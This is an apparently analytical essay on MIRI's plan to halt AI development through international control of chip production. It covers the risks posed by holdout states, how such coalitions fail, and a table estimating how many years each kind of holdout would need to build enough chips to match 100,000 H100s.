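MIRI's team admits that containment would not remove the danger. It says a single reckless project could cancel out everyone else's restraint, and a halt joined only by cautious countries would leave AI development to careless ones. Members might also abandon the agreement and race if they doubted they could stop a holdout in time. Better algorithms could eventually make up for a holdout's lack of chips, though the team thinks this would take many years.

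The team offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments deal with countries that seek forbidden technology, but they are awkward examples. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons despite severe sanctions. Iran's nuclear programme was sabotaged for years before Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. MIRI wants adherence at least equal to the treaty's, but four nuclear-armed states are outside that treaty. Although the world has lived with all four, by MIRI's account it would not survive one uncontrolled superintelligence.

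MIRI's best reply is that a fab is much harder to build than a crude bomb. Building one takes years and depends on foreign suppliers throughout, and a brief power failure can ruin the wafers inside. The coalition would therefore have time for sanctions to work, and if they failed, it could probably stop a small country's fab by cutting off its electricity or spare parts. I would not rely on that once the fab had made enough chips to fill a data centre.

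The plan is much weaker if China is the holdout. China can make most of its own tools, has a huge economy, and could answer an attack on its fabs with nuclear weapons. Threats of sabotage might still deter it, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but great powers would then be threatening each other rather than policing an outsider. The withdrawal terms would not help much either, because a government that left in order to race would be unlikely to spend a year disabling its own chips. Its refusal would mainly warn the other countries.

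Coalitions also break up. In March 2024 Russia, which had begun using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. A country that wanted to make AI chips might be able to offer a coalition member something just as useful. Members could also attack the wrong target, as the United States did when it misread Saddam Hussein's obstruction of weapons inspections. A secret line processing a few hundred wafers a month would look much like a university or military research line.

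### How many years each holdout would need

The ranges below are rough inferences from these cases. Each estimates the time from a holdout's decision to start building factories until it has enough new chips to match 100,000 H100s. Training a model would take several more months.

| Holdout | Assumptions | Years |
|---|---|---|
| China never joins | It keeps its present fabs and uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Less than 1 |
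| China joins, then leaves | Its fabs have been making phone chips, and it must restart memory production for AI | 1 to 2 |
| China leaves after dismantling its advanced fabs | It keeps its engineers and can make DUV machines | 5 to 10 |
| Rich newcomer with foreign help | ASML and other suppliers sell to it because the agreement has failed | 5 to 7 |
| Rich newcomer with older machines | It buys second-hand or Chinese DUV machines and accepts weaker chips | 8 to 15 |
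| Rich newcomer alone | It must develop its own lithography | 20 or more |
| Signatory cheats in a working fab | It can also obtain memory and packaging secretly | 0.5 to 1 |
| Signatory builds a secret line | It has experienced engineers and hid suitable machines before the halt | 2 to 4 |

The range for a secret line is based mostly on Rapidus, which took about three years from its founding to produce working transistors. An experienced chipmaking state could skip much of the learning but would lose time hiding its work. If it had no hidden machines, it would have to develop its own, much as China is trying to do with EUV, and the wait could exceed ten years.

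China's range is short because 100,000 H100-equivalents is a low threshold for a country that already makes AI chips. China would need far longer to produce leading-edge chips on its own machines. The insiders' date of 2030 for first test chips suggests five to ten years before useful production, while UBS and the Korean specialists would put it later. Losing ASML's servicing before Chinese DUV machines were reliable would delay even China's production of older generations of chips. A breakthrough in mirrors or memory stacking would speed China up.

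The cluster a holdout needs will also shrink as algorithms improve. If training efficiency tripled every year, a job for 100,000 H100s would need only about 10,000 after two years, and their processors would fit on about 530 wafers. That would help a newcomer with poor machines most, and it would make a secret production line harder to find.

Governments can lengthen several of these timelines before any halt begins. They could record the location of every advanced lithography machine, buy up old ones before brokers do, and place inspectors in memory and packaging plants first. These steps would do little about China's existing fabs unless China signed the agreement.
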